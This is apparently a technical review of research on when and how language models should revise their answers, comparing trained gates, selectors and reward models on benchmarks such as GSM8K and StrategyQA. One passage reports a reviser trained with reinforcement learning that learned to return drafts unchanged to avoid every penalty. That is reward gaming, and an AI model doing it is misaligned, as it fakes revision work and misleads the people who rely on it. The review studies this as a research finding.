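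Both datasets come with subquestions that correspond to the steps of a solution, and Shridhar and colleagues put these before the label in every training example. The Asker therefore learns to read a problem and an answer, generate the questions that a complete solution has to settle, and then predict whether the answer settles them all. If the Asker predicts that it doesn't, the generator receives the problem again with the Asker's questions and writes a revision. On StrategyQA, the generator also receives relevant facts from the dataset, which an ordinary user would have to find first.

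Each of the Asker's training examples lists subquestions and then gives a verdict that depends only on whether the final answer matched the key. The subquestions for a problem are the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and the Asker never answers them, so the examples don't demonstrate checking.

In one of the paper's examples, a shop's loyalty card gives $1 off the next purchase for every $20 spent. A customer who spent $80 last time now makes purchases totaling $43 and uses the rewards along with a coupon worth twice as much. The rewards are worth $4 and the coupon $8, so the customer pays $31. The generator calculated both amounts, but it treated the $8 as the rewards, left out the coupon and answered 35.

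When prompted to check its own work, the generator output that its reasoning was correct and repeated it. The Asker generated three questions, about how much the customer got in rewards, what the coupon was worth, and how much the customer paid, and marked the answer as not resolving all of them. With these questions in its prompt, the generator calculated $4, $8 and then $31. In another example, about phone charging time, the Asker generated similar questions about a correct answer and marked it as needing no revision. Both examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it succeeds.

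Every equation in the wrong loyalty-card answer is true: 80 ÷ 20 = 4, 2 × 4 = 8, and 43 − 8 = 35. The mistake is in the plan, so a program that checked only the arithmetic would have missed it.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a detector that checks whether a solution's arithmetic and dependencies are consistent. It reached an AUROC of 0.741, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one; guessing would give 0.5. The detector could not do much better because 67.1% of the failures contained no false equation. It flagged solutions with wrong plans even less often than it flagged correct ones. Labels based on final answers at least give a trained gate examples of bad plans to learn from.

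### The Asker and self-judgement compared

The table below compares accuracy at the gate stage, where the system keeps every revision the gate requests. All methods in a row start from the same first answers. "Chat" and "Instruct" are differently trained versions of the two generators.

| Generator and benchmark | First answer | Self-judgement | 7B Asker | 13B Asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 70B, GSM8K | 59.7% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 62.7% |
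| LLaMA 70B Chat, GSM8K | 58.9% | 58.8% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 77.7% | 78.5% | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| ChatGPT Instruct, GSM8K | 71.3% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| LLaMA 70B, StrategyQA | 74.5% | 75.2% | 76.2% | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 73.6% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

Both Askers beat self-judgement in every row, the 13B by 2.9 to 6.1 points and the 7B by 1.1 to 3.9. The smaller differences amount to few questions. For LLaMA 70B on GSM8K, the 7B Asker's advantage is about 20 of 1,319 problems and the 13B Asker's is about 38. On StrategyQA, using the 7B Asker gained ChatGPT about one correct answer out of 458 over its initial answers. The consistent advantage across generators is better evidence than any single row.

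The paper's text compares the ChatGPT results with a score of 78.6%, but that score comes from first answers written with a different reasoning method. The comparable self-judgement score is the 78.5% in the table. The 7B Asker's result for ChatGPT on GSM8K comes from revisions written without subquestions, and self-judgement scored 78.2% with revisions of that kind. Neither correction changes the ranking.

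Accuracy after revision measures a gate only indirectly, because it also depends on how well the generator revises. The Asker's questions could improve the revisions, so the table's self-judgement scores for GSM8K come from runs in which the generator also revised with subquestions. For LLaMA 70B, adding subquestions to self-judgement raised accuracy only from 59.1% to 59.8%, so most of the 13B Asker's advantage probably comes from better choices about what to revise. The 13B Asker also requested fewer revisions than the 7B Asker, 36% against 48%.

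The comparison still favours the Asker in one way, because it was trained on thousands of labelled GSM8K answers while the generator had only a prompt. The results show that a small model trained on a task can make better revision decisions than a larger model without that training, but they are little evidence of which would judge better after the same training. Training a task-specific gate does take little compute, since the 7B Asker needed about one GPU-hour.

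GPT-4 is the hardest test because the Askers were much weaker than it. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 91.9% to 93.3% with the 7B Asker and to 93.7% with the 13B. The 13B Asker's gain amounts to about 24 more correct answers, compared with 107 wrong answers on the first attempt. There was no run in which GPT-4 judged for itself whether to revise the same first answers.

Skill at mathematics does seem to help a model judge answers. Shridhar and colleagues replaced the LLaMA gates with MetaMath models, which are LLaMA models of the same sizes trained on more than 250,000 mathematical examples. LLaMA 70B's accuracy after revision rose from 61.3% to 62.3% with the 7B gate and from 62.7% to 64.1% with the 13B gate, and both gates triggered fewer revisions.

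### Why a yes-or-no Asker never requested a revision

Shridhar and colleagues also trained Askers to output only "Yes" or "No", without writing any questions first. Every version approved every answer, so the generator never revised anything. The researchers relate this to language models' tendency to prefer their own predictions. That explanation fits poorly because these Askers judged a much larger model's answers, not their own.

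The choice of cut-off could explain the result more simply. At temperature zero, the Asker would write "Yes" only if it put the chance of an error above 50%. LLaMA 70B answered about 60% of the test questions correctly. If its training samples were right about as often, an Asker that had not learned to tell right answers from wrong ones would put the chance of an error at about 40% for every question and always write "No".

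A gate that never requests a revision may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it could separate answers with a 20% risk of error from answers with a 45% risk. It would approve both groups, even though revising the riskier group would be worthwhile in both of the worked cases earlier in this report, where the break-even thresholds were 13.5% and 35%.

A later paper, *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by weighting its gate's training examples so that right and wrong answers count equally in total. With these weights, an answer scores below one half when its chance of being right is lower than the average for the training samples. For a generator that is right 60% of the time, the gate would flag answers with a risk of error above 40%, not 50%. ART does not weight the Asker's training examples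 this way.

The questions may also have helped by giving the model more to learn. A yes-or-no example provides one word to predict, while the full version provides several questions about the structure of the problem. Cobbe and colleagues similarly kept text prediction in their verifier's training, which improved its judgements. The questions also come between the answer and the verdict, so the model can use them as a list of what the solution should contain when it gives its verdict. In the loyalty-card example, that list included the coupon the generator had overlooked.

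Recent evidence from prompting suggests that asking questions helps models detect their wrong answers slightly better. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In one method, the model planned questions about the facts and calculations behind its response, answered them without seeing that response, and then compared the results. This raised the share of wrong answers that it flagged from 55% to 59%, while the share of right answers that it left alone stayed the same. The gain was only four points even though the model answered its questions, which the Asker doesn't do.

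Searching harder for mistakes can also make a judge too strict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found prompts that let small models detect the vast majority of reasoning errors in proofs. Some of these prompts also made the models reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

A trained gate does not need to generate questions, since neither Oh and colleagues' gate nor Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers do. The Asker most likely failed because its training combined a one-word target with a 50% cut-off, though only a direct test could settle this. One test would be to train a yes-or-no Asker on balanced labels, or to lower its cut-off, and see whether it still approved everything.

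### Why outcome models are pessimistic about steps

An outcome reward model, like Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers, is trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) studied how well such a model can also identify where a solution went wrong. They divided revision into three problems: when to revise, where to start, and how to write the correction.

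The researchers built all their models from Llama 2, in 7B and 13B versions, and each judge was the same size as its generator. To build the generator, they sampled 96 answers to each training question, fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. The 7B generator then solved 48.5% of GSM8K problems, and the 13B generator solved 53%. They trained the outcome reward model on more samples from these generators, labelled by whether the final answer was correct.

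The model produces a score after every step. At the end of a solution, the score estimates whether the final answer is right. In the middle, it estimates something else. If *Q* is the question and *P* the steps so far, the score approximates

probability(final answer is right | *Q*, *P*, this generator continues from *P*).

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, this quantity is the generator's value function. It depends on what the generator is likely to do next as well as on the steps already written. If the generator usually fails at division, a problem that requires division gets a low score before the generator has written anything, and so does a valid first step. Anyone who treats the first low score as the location of a mistake will then revise sound reasoning. Havrilla and colleagues call the scoring model overly pessimistic about intermediate steps.

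They instead wanted a score that depends only on the steps already written, close to 1 if they contain no mistake and close to 0 if they contain one that leads to a wrong answer. An ideal solver would provide such a score, because it could finish the problem from any valid starting point. They approximated this solver by sampling eight continuations from the generator at each step of a solution and labelling the step valid if any of them reached the right final answer. They called the model trained on these labels a stepwise outcome reward model.

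Using eight attempts makes the labels less pessimistic because a step gets a "valid" label if any attempt reaches the right answer. If the generator succeeds from a valid step with probability *q*, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸. A valid step from which it succeeds only 20% of the time therefore gets a "valid" label 83% of the time. But the rule also mislabels some faulty steps. If the generator reaches the right answer from a faulty step 5% of the time, that step gets a "valid" label 34% of the time.

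Havrilla and colleagues cleaned up the labels in three ways. If a later step was valid, they marked all earlier steps valid too. They accepted a successful continuation only if it used the earlier intermediate results, which removed many lucky guesses. They also balanced valid and invalid labels at each position in the solution. Without this, most early steps are valid and most late ones invalid, so a model can score well using only the position. When they labelled 257 steps from 64 solutions by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic ones 94% of the time.

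The table gives each model's accuracy on GSM8K. The "balanced" version is an outcome reward model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each question.

| | Steps, 7B | Steps, 13B | Final answers, 7B | Final answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 74% | 73% | 82% | 85% |
| Balanced outcome reward model | 73% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| Stepwise model | 79% | 81% | 79% | 80% |

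The stepwise model judged steps more accurately than the outcome model but was less accurate on final answers. Balancing the outcome labels removed the obvious pessimism but left step accuracy almost unchanged. On SVAMP, a set of easier arithmetic problems, the 13B stepwise model's step accuracy was only two points higher, at 87% against 85%. The small gap fits the explanation, since a generator that solves most problems is closer to the ideal solver.

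The 13B model's eight-point gain in step accuracy should be treated with some caution because Havrilla and colleagues produced the test labels with the same eight-continuation rule as the stepwise model's training labels. The outcome reward model was therefore evaluated on the definition of a valid step that the stepwise model had been trained on. The 94% agreement with hand labels suggests that this did not distort the result much.

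An outcome reward model's pessimism can even help it judge final answers. If the generator usually fails at division, the fact that a problem needs division is useful evidence that the generator's answer is wrong, even though it doesn't identify a mistake. An outcome reward model can use this evidence, but a stepwise model mostly can't. The simpler outcome labels are therefore the better choice for training a model to decide when to revise.

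Training on human labels for individual steps did not produce a better detector either. Havrilla and colleagues trained a 7B model on human labels for the steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model classified such steps with 91% accuracy, but it was only 58% accurate at predicting whether final answers from the researchers' own generator were right.

### What happens when the reviser decides for itself

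Havrilla and colleagues also trained separate models to write the revisions. To train a model to rewrite whole answers, they paired wrong solutions with right solutions to the same question. For local revisions, they placed a marker before the first faulty step and paired the wrong solution with a successful continuation from the step before the error. At test time, they used a reward model to place the marker.

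Given only wrong drafts from the 13B generator on GSM8K, whole-answer revision fixed 28.1%, and local revision fixed 28.3% when the stepwise model located the error. The two methods often succeeded on different problems, so 41.2% of the drafts were fixed by at least one of them. Local revision can repair a slip near the end of a solution without rewriting the rest, while whole-answer revision can avoid a valid approach that the model is bad at completing.

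But when the revisers received every draft and had to decide for themselves what to change, whole-answer revision raised accuracy by at most one point, and it lowered the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K. By the formula from the first section, fixing 28.1% of the 13B generator's wrong drafts should add about 13 points. If the net gain was at most one point, the reviser must also have made enough correct answers wrong to lose about 12 points, a harm rate of at least 23%.

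A gate could prevent most of that damage. The outcome reward model judged 85% of final answers correctly. Suppose it flagged 85% of the wrong drafts and 15% of the right ones, and revision fixed 28% of the flagged wrong drafts and spoiled 23% of the flagged right ones. Revision would then raise accuracy by about 9 points while rewriting 48% of the drafts. The real gain could be smaller, because flagged answers may well be harder to fix or easier to spoil than average. Still, a judge this accurate could make a nearly useless reviser useful without any change to the reviser.

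Reinforcement learning did not teach the reviser to decide when to revise. In an experiment with a weaker generator, the reviser received a positive reward for correcting a wrong draft and a negative reward for making a right one wrong. It learned to return the draft's answer unchanged, which avoids every penalty, and accuracy stayed at 36%. Changing the rewards did not solve the problem.

### From 53% to 65% by choosing among three answers

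For their best result, Havrilla and colleagues used the outcome reward model as a selector rather than to decide which drafts to revise. They generated a whole-answer revision and a local revision of every draft, scored all three candidates with the reward model, and returned the one with the highest score. This raised the 13B generator's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%, but it required two revisions for every question, including those the generator had already answered correctly.

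Having three candidates instead of one gives a system an advantage, even if the extra candidates are not revisions. Havrilla and colleagues therefore compared a draft and its two revisions with three ordinary answers from the generator, ranked by an outcome reward model. The draft and revisions scored about 8 points higher on GSM8K, so extra attempts alone explain only a minor part of the 12-point rise. On SVAMP, three ordinary answers were a much stronger alternative than on GSM8K.

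The selector still missed many good revisions. At least one revision was right for 41.2% of the wrong drafts, so a perfect selector would have reached about 72%. The outcome reward model gained 12 of the 19 points available.

The training objective also mattered. In a separate test with the 7B model, Havrilla and colleagues trained one model to classify each answer as right or wrong and another to score the right answer in a pair above the wrong one. When used to choose among the generator's samples, the classifier reached 56% and the pairwise model 47%.

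### Step labels on harder problems

The eight-continuation rule works less well on problems that are hard for the generator. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7B Qwen model from Alibaba on labels from this rule and another on human labels. Both copies then had to find the first faulty step in a solution or accept it as correct. The test included competition-level problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

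| | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations: first errors found | 67.1% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| Human labels: first errors found | 53.1% | 35.7% | 29.8% |
| Eight continuations: correct solutions accepted | 90.2% | 28.0% | 41.9% |
| Human labels: correct solutions accepted | 95.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% |

The model trained on automatic labels found more errors on GSM8K, but it rejected 72% of correct solutions on OlympiadBench. A system that used it to choose which answers to revise would send back most of the correct ones on that benchmark.

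The formula for eight attempts suggests a reason. If the generator can finish a hard problem from a valid step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail about two-thirds of the time, and the rule labels the step invalid. Using eight attempts was meant to prevent this mistake. The rule can also label a faulty step valid, because a strong model may still reach the right answer from it. Zhang and colleagues reduced both problems by having a 72B language model mark the same solutions and keeping only the examples where both methods placed the error in the same location. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, did much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all of the 72B model's labels.

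Better generators have not removed this difficulty. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that labels based on continuations still depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. It also corrects for a newer source of error, which arises when a model reflects on its own work and recovers from a mistake, making the faulty step look valid. A gate trained on labels based on the final answer avoids this noise because those labels don't involve continuations.

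### The recipe in 2026

Researchers now distinguish judges that output only a score from judges that write out an assessment. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), written assessments have attracted more attention because they generalise better to new problems. Training has also shifted from imitating example judgements to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for reaching the right verdict. The Asker, an early compromise between the two kinds of judge, wrote text before its verdict, but it needed a dataset with ready-made subquestions to imitate. Reinforcement learning can work without those subquestions.

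The scoring approach is still in use, and a November 2026 study by Oh and colleagues compares it with self-judgement more cleanly than ART did. The study's generators are diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right. The main one, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters and is much weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

For GSM8K, Oh and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 2,000 training questions and labelled every partial answer by its eventual result. Their judge reuses the generator's network and adds about 1% more parameters. The generator writes in blocks of 32 tokens. After each block, the judge scores the unfinished answer, and if the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives to that block. The judge scores these too, and the system keeps the original block unless an alternative scores higher. The system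 can try alternatives up to three times per problem.

Oh and colleagues then kept this procedure fixed and changed only the source of the score. They tuned the cut-off for each source separately.

| Source of the score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No regeneration | 68.7% |
| Generator prompted to say whether the partial answer is correct | 67.9% |
| Generator's confidence in its own tokens | 72.2% |
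| Small classifier trained on the generator's unchanged internal states | 74.2% |
| Full trained judge | 78.8% |

The generator's own verdicts made the result slightly worse, while the trained judge added 10.1 points with the same opportunities to regenerate. The small classifier added 5.5 points using the generator's internal states, so those states contain usable information about errors that is missing from the generator's yes-or-no verdicts. Each score determines both when to regenerate and which block to keep, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing when to regenerate.

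After one block, the judge flagged 76% of the solutions that would end up wrong and 22% of those that would end up right, and about 39% of its flags were false alarms. The full procedure corrected 154 of the 413 wrong answers and, judging by the final accuracy, spoiled only about 21 of the 906 right ones. Keeping the original block unless an alternative scored higher presumably stopped many false alarms from turning right answers into wrong ones.

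The cut-off had little effect on GSM8K, where accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 79.2% as Oh and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9. On a harder set of competition problems, accuracy was highest at 0.5, the value they had chosen on GSM8K. Lower cut-offs left errors undetected on these problems, and higher ones caused too much correct work to be regenerated.

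## Choosing between the original and the revised answer

A gate acts before the revision exists, so it cannot check whether the revision fixes a mistake or introduces one. A selector compares both answers and can reject a bad revision but, as Zhang notes, only after the compute to generate it has been used. A selector used alone needs a revision of every answer. If a gate runs first, the selector needs only the revisions that the gate requested, so any saving in compute comes from the gate.

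### How accurate a selector has to be

A selector's choice between the original and the revised answer changes the score only when exactly one of them is right. Always keeping the revision already gets some of those cases right, so a selector is worth adding only if it gets more of them right.

In the BoolQ example from the first section, the hypothetical gate's revisions corrected 73 answers and spoiled 16. Keeping every revision is therefore right in 73 of the 89 cases where revision changed whether the answer was correct, or 82%. A selector that chose correctly 62% of the time, roughly the rate implied by ChatGPT's self-selection in *SCREWS*, would keep 45 of the corrected answers and 6 of the spoiled ones. The net gain would fall from 57 answers to 39.

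Without the gate, revision fixed 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 correct ones, so always keeping the original is right in 57% of these 281 cases. A selector that is right 62% of the time would do slightly better. A good gate makes it harder for a selector to help, because the gate already prevents most of the bad revisions that the selector could undo.

A selector can correct a wrong answer only when another candidate is right. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) measured how often different selectors did this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In 339 of 2,888 runs with five candidate programs each, the first program was wrong and another was right. A language model from the generator's family, with no training as a selector, fixed 199 of these but also replaced 98 right programs with wrong ones. Running the tests published with each problem fixed 235 and replaced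 no right programs with wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 88% of the candidate sets contained five identical answers, and language models acting as selectors lowered accuracy.

### How the Truster learns

ART's selector, the Truster, is a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. Shridhar and colleagues trained it on 15,000 pairs of solutions to GSM8K training problems, each pair containing one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The Truster gives each solution a score, *r*, and the system returns the solution with the higher score. Training minimises

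loss = −log σ(*r*(correct) − *r*(incorrect)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here that value acts as the model's probability that the correct solution is the better of the two. The loss is close to zero when the correct solution scores far above the incorrect one, and it grows steadily as the correct solution falls further behind.

Suppose the Truster gives 2.0 to a solution to the cookie problem that reaches 6 and 0.5 to one that reaches 3. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1.5, σ would be 0.18, and the loss would be 1.70. The size of the gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to 1 − σ, so the wrongly ordered pair has about four and a half times as much influence on training.

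The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would produce the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A Truster score can therefore rank two answers to the same problem, but on its own it doesn't give the error probability that the break-even rule requires.

Shridhar and colleagues had two reasons not to train the Truster on pairs of first answers and their revisions. They found that the revision gave the same final answer as the original in 80% of cases, so in most pairs neither answer is the better choice. They also wanted the Truster to recognise correct solutions, not a style of writing. Revisions built around the Asker's questions look different from first answers, so if the revision was the correct answer in most of the useful pairs, a model could do well in training by picking whatever looked like a revision.

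They therefore returned to the answers they had sampled for the Asker and paired right ones with wrong ones, which gave them plenty of pairs where one answer was clearly better. As a result, the Truster was trained on pairs of first attempts, although its task was to compare first attempts with revisions.

### What the Truster added

The next table separates the selectors' contributions from those of the gates. On the left, the 13B Asker requests revisions and the Truster chooses between the original and revised answers. On the right, the generator does both, in the same runs as in the previous section.

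| Generator and benchmark | After 13B Asker | After Truster | Added | After self-judgement | After self-selection | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 70B, GSM8K | 62.74% | 63.85% | 1.11 | 59.83% | 60.43% | 0.60 |
| LLaMA 70B Chat, GSM8K | 63.00% | 63.30% | 0.30 | 58.83% | 59.55% | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 82.18% | 82.64% | 0.46 | 78.46% | 78.89% | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT Instruct, GSM8K | 78.46% | 79.86% | 1.40 | 72.32% | 72.85% | 0.53 |
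| GPT-4, GSM8K | 93.72% | 94.08% | 0.36 | no comparable run | | |
| LLaMA 70B, StrategyQA | 78.38% | 78.44% | 0.06 | 75.15% | 75.74% | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 75.76% | 75.86% | 0.10 | 70.52% | 74.89% | 4.37 |

On GSM8K, the Truster improved every generator's score, but only by about 4 to 18 questions out of 1,319. Self-selection added about 6 to 10 questions. Most of ART's lead over self-judgement existed before either selector ran. With ChatGPT, the lead was 3.7 points after the gates and 3.8 after the selectors.

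The two selectors chose among different revisions, so their similar gains don't show that they were equally good. The Asker was better at deciding when to revise and probably left fewer bad revisions to undo. For LLaMA 70B, the 13B Asker requested about 475 revisions. If 80% of them repeated the original answer, about 95 changed it. The net gain at that stage was about 40 questions, so revision can have made at most 28 right answers wrong. A perfect selector could have added at most 2.1 points by restoring them, and the Truster added 1.1.

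On the same assumption, the Truster chose correctly in at least 86% of the cases where the choice mattered, compared with about 71% for keeping every revision. That would make it a good selector with little left to do. The estimate is rough because flagged answers may well change more than 20% of the time, which would lower the Truster's implied accuracy.

The Truster made no measurable improvement on StrategyQA. Both gains in the table are smaller than 0.22 points, which is the value of one question out of 458. Shridhar and colleagues say this is because a model can't easily rank two factual claims without knowing the true facts. The Truster also had only 2,300 training pairs for this benchmark.

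ChatGPT's self-selection did much better there, but mainly because ChatGPT's own revisions had lowered accuracy by about three points, which left more errors to correct. Choosing between the answers raised accuracy to 74.89%, above the 74.04% that ChatGPT reached with the 7B Asker and the Truster. With the 13B Asker, ART led by one point, or about four questions.

### What "50% more" counts

Shridhar and colleagues also report that on GSM8K the Truster reverted to the original answer about 50% more often than self-selection did. The increase is relative, so if self-selection had reverted 20 times, the Truster would have reverted about 30 times. This figure counts rejected revisions and doesn't measure how often either system triggered a revision, which the gate decides.

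The published paper interprets the extra reversions as a sign that the Truster is better at recognising errors. The higher accuracy is consistent with that interpretation, but the number of reversions alone can't establish it. Reverting helps only when the original answer was right and the revision was wrong. The paper doesn't report how many reversions met that condition, or whether both selectors saw the same revisions.

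A selector can easily reject too many good revisions. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) audits an automatic judge that accepted or rejected revisions of written work from two sizes of generator. A separate scoring model preferred about 70% of the accepted revisions to their drafts, so the judge was useful, but the scoring model also preferred 51–52% of the rejected revisions. By this measure, the judge rejected 132 improvements from the smaller generator and 143 from the larger one, while accepting only 33 and 17 revisions that made the writing worse.

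### The five-point gain

For the LLaMA generators, small models don't achieve the five-point gain over self-refinement that ART's abstract reports with "a much smaller model as the decision maker". The largest gain is for LLaMA 70B Chat, from 59.55% with self-selection to 64.40% with ART, using an Asker as large as the generator. The 13B Asker reaches 63.30%, a gain of 3.8 points, and the 7B Asker reaches 61.18%, a gain of 1.6. The introduction's claim that a 7B model can beat LLaMA 70B's self-refinement by up to five points doesn't match these results.

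The small models did better with ChatGPT Instruct. The 13B Asker and the Truster reached 79.86%, seven points above self-selection, and about six of those points came from the gate. With ChatGPT on StrategyQA, the gain is 5.2 points after the gate alone but shrinks to 1.0 once both systems can choose between the two answers.

Shridhar and colleagues also claim that ART scores about seven points higher than Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. They compare ART's 82.64% with 75.10%, but in their table, 75.10% is the result of Huang and colleagues' experiment, and Self-Refine's result is 75.00%. More importantly, ART started from more accurate first answers, at 77.71%, compared with 74.58% for Self-Refine and 75.90% for Huang and colleagues. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points with ART and 0.4 points with Self-Refine, so a fairer estimate of ART's advantage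 is 4.5 points.

### Trained selectors in 2026

A cleaner test has a trained selector and the generator choose among the same answers. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, but with sets of eight independent answers rather than an original and its revision. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to read several solutions and pick the best one, rewarding it when its pick was correct. Each set of solutions used in training included both correct and incorrect ones, with at most half correct, and all of them came from the 1.7B model before this training.

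They then gave the trained selector answers from Qwen3-8B, a generator almost five times its size. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

| Choosing among eight answers from Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single answer | 76.3% | 69.2% | 40.4% | 55.8% |
| Most common answer | 83.8% | 76.7% | 50.0% | not applicable |
| Untrained 1.7B selector | 78.8% | 72.9% | 46.3% | 55.6% |
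| Trained 1.7B selector | 85.8% | 78.3% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B choosing for itself | 86.3% | 78.3% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 90.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% | 67.0% |

The trained selector's LiveCodeBench score comes from a version trained on programming problems. In mathematics, the trained small model selected answers as well as the generator did, but not clearly better. In programming, training closed only about a third of the gap between the small model and the generator.

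The advantage over self-selection is much clearer when the generator is also small. Given its own answers to AIME 2024, the untrained 1.7B model reached 48.8%, and the trained version reached 65.0%. Taking the most common answer gave 63.3%, but that method doesn't work when there is only one original and one revision.

A selector also has less to gain from choosing between an answer and its revision than from choosing between independent answers. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) paired different models in 48 combinations. When both models answered independently, an oracle choosing between their answers beat the stronger model by 7.5 points on average. When the stronger model instead reviewed the weaker one's answer, an oracle choosing between the original and reviewed versions beat the stronger model by only 0.6 points. Reviewers tended to follow the answer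 they were given, even when they could solve the problem alone. The 80% of ART revisions that repeated the original answer suggest a similar problem when a model revises its own work.

Zhang and Shrestha also trained a small classifier to choose between the independent answers using their lengths, their token probabilities and whether they agreed. It beat the stronger model by 1.2 points and the two directions of review by 2.7 and 4.2 points. Picking the answer with the higher average token probability, which needs no labels, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model. The classifier therefore needed the labelled examples, and even with them it captured only about 15% of the available gain.

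*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no clear sign that four models favored their own drafts. They accepted verified corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that had not written the draft did, although the experiment could not rule out a bias of up to about 13 points. Such a bias would be another reason to use a separate selector.

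Whether a selector reads the answers together or separately may matter more. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found that models chose better among their own solutions when they read and rated two at a time than when they rated each one alone. The improvement was as large as 10%. They argue that this is because a model has no stable scale for rating a solution in isolation. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) also found an advantage for comparing pairs when the candidates were equally good.

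These results support the Truster's design less directly than they might seem to. The Truster's loss compares two solutions, but its formula scores each one separately. Havrilla and colleagues' pairwise model, which worked the same way, did worse than a plain right-or-wrong classifier.

The closest recent counterpart to the Truster is a trained 7B selector in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studies teams of models that pass information to one another. The system finds a team member that lacks a relevant fact, supplies the fact and reruns the affected steps. The selector then chooses between the original and the new answer. Unlike the Truster, it also receives information about how the new answer was produced.

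On 230 requests that required web tools, the original answers scored 0.635 and the full system scored 0.686. The score was 0.662 when GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote the answers, acted as the judge, but the two selectors had different candidates, so these scores don't compare them directly. Tests that removed parts of the system are more informative. Adopting every new answer scored 0.673, and a trained selector without the record of what had changed inside the team scored 0.671. Training on right and wrong outcomes therefore improved on accepting every new answer only when the selector's input also showed whether the new answer had used the new information.

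Gong and colleagues' selector estimates the probability that the new answer is better, *b*, and the probability that it is worse, *w*. A separate model predicts the original's score, *s*, between 0 and 1. The system adopts the new answer only if

*b*(1 − *s*) > *ws*.

In one case the original answer correctly reported that a link-shortening service had failed because an access token was missing. The new answer was a fluent tutorial that left out the failure. The selector estimated *b* at 0.37 and *w* at 0.06. Those two values alone would favour the tutorial, but *s* was 0.94, so the left side was 0.022 and the right side 0.056, and the system kept the original. Adopting the tutorial would have lowered the request's score from 1 to 0.

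Comparing *b* with *w* directly scored 0.674 across all the requests, which is 0.012 lower than the weighted rule. Unlike the weighted rule, the direct comparison doesn't account for how much a revision could raise or lower the score. For example, revising an original that scores 0.94 can gain at most 0.06 but lose as much as 0.94.

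## How often to revise, and what it does to accuracy

In early results, trained gates sent back a larger share of first answers (the revision rate) than a generator that checked itself. In *SCREWS*, self-ask flagged 5–15% of ChatGPT's answers to GSM8K, whereas ART's trained Askers flagged 27–48% of LLaMA 70B's. But about 40% of LLaMA 70B's first answers were wrong, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's in *SCREWS*, and Shridhar and colleagues give no rate for LLaMA 70B judging its own answers. These figures therefore can't show whether training raised the revision rate.

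### Better Askers revised less

The four Askers below judged the same first answers by LLaMA 70B, 59.7% of which were right. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and the number of test problems (1,319).

| Asker | Revision rate | Accuracy after revision | Net gain in right answers | Revisions per answer gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 48% | 61.3% | 21 | 30 |
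| LLaMA 13B | 36% | 62.7% | 40 | 12 |
| MetaMath 7B | 35% | 62.3% | 34 | 14 |
| MetaMath 13B | 27% | 64.1% | 57 | 6 |

A high revision rate doesn't show that an Asker is good at deciding which answers to revise. The 7B LLaMA Asker flagged more answers than the generator got wrong, so at least 8% of all answers were correct but flagged by mistake. The MetaMath 13B Asker flagged so few that it must have missed at least a third of the errors, yet it produced the highest accuracy.

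Shridhar and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the share of answers revised. For both ChatGPT and LLaMA 70B, accuracy peaked when about 30–35% of answers were revised. Revising every answer lowered accuracy below that of the first answers.

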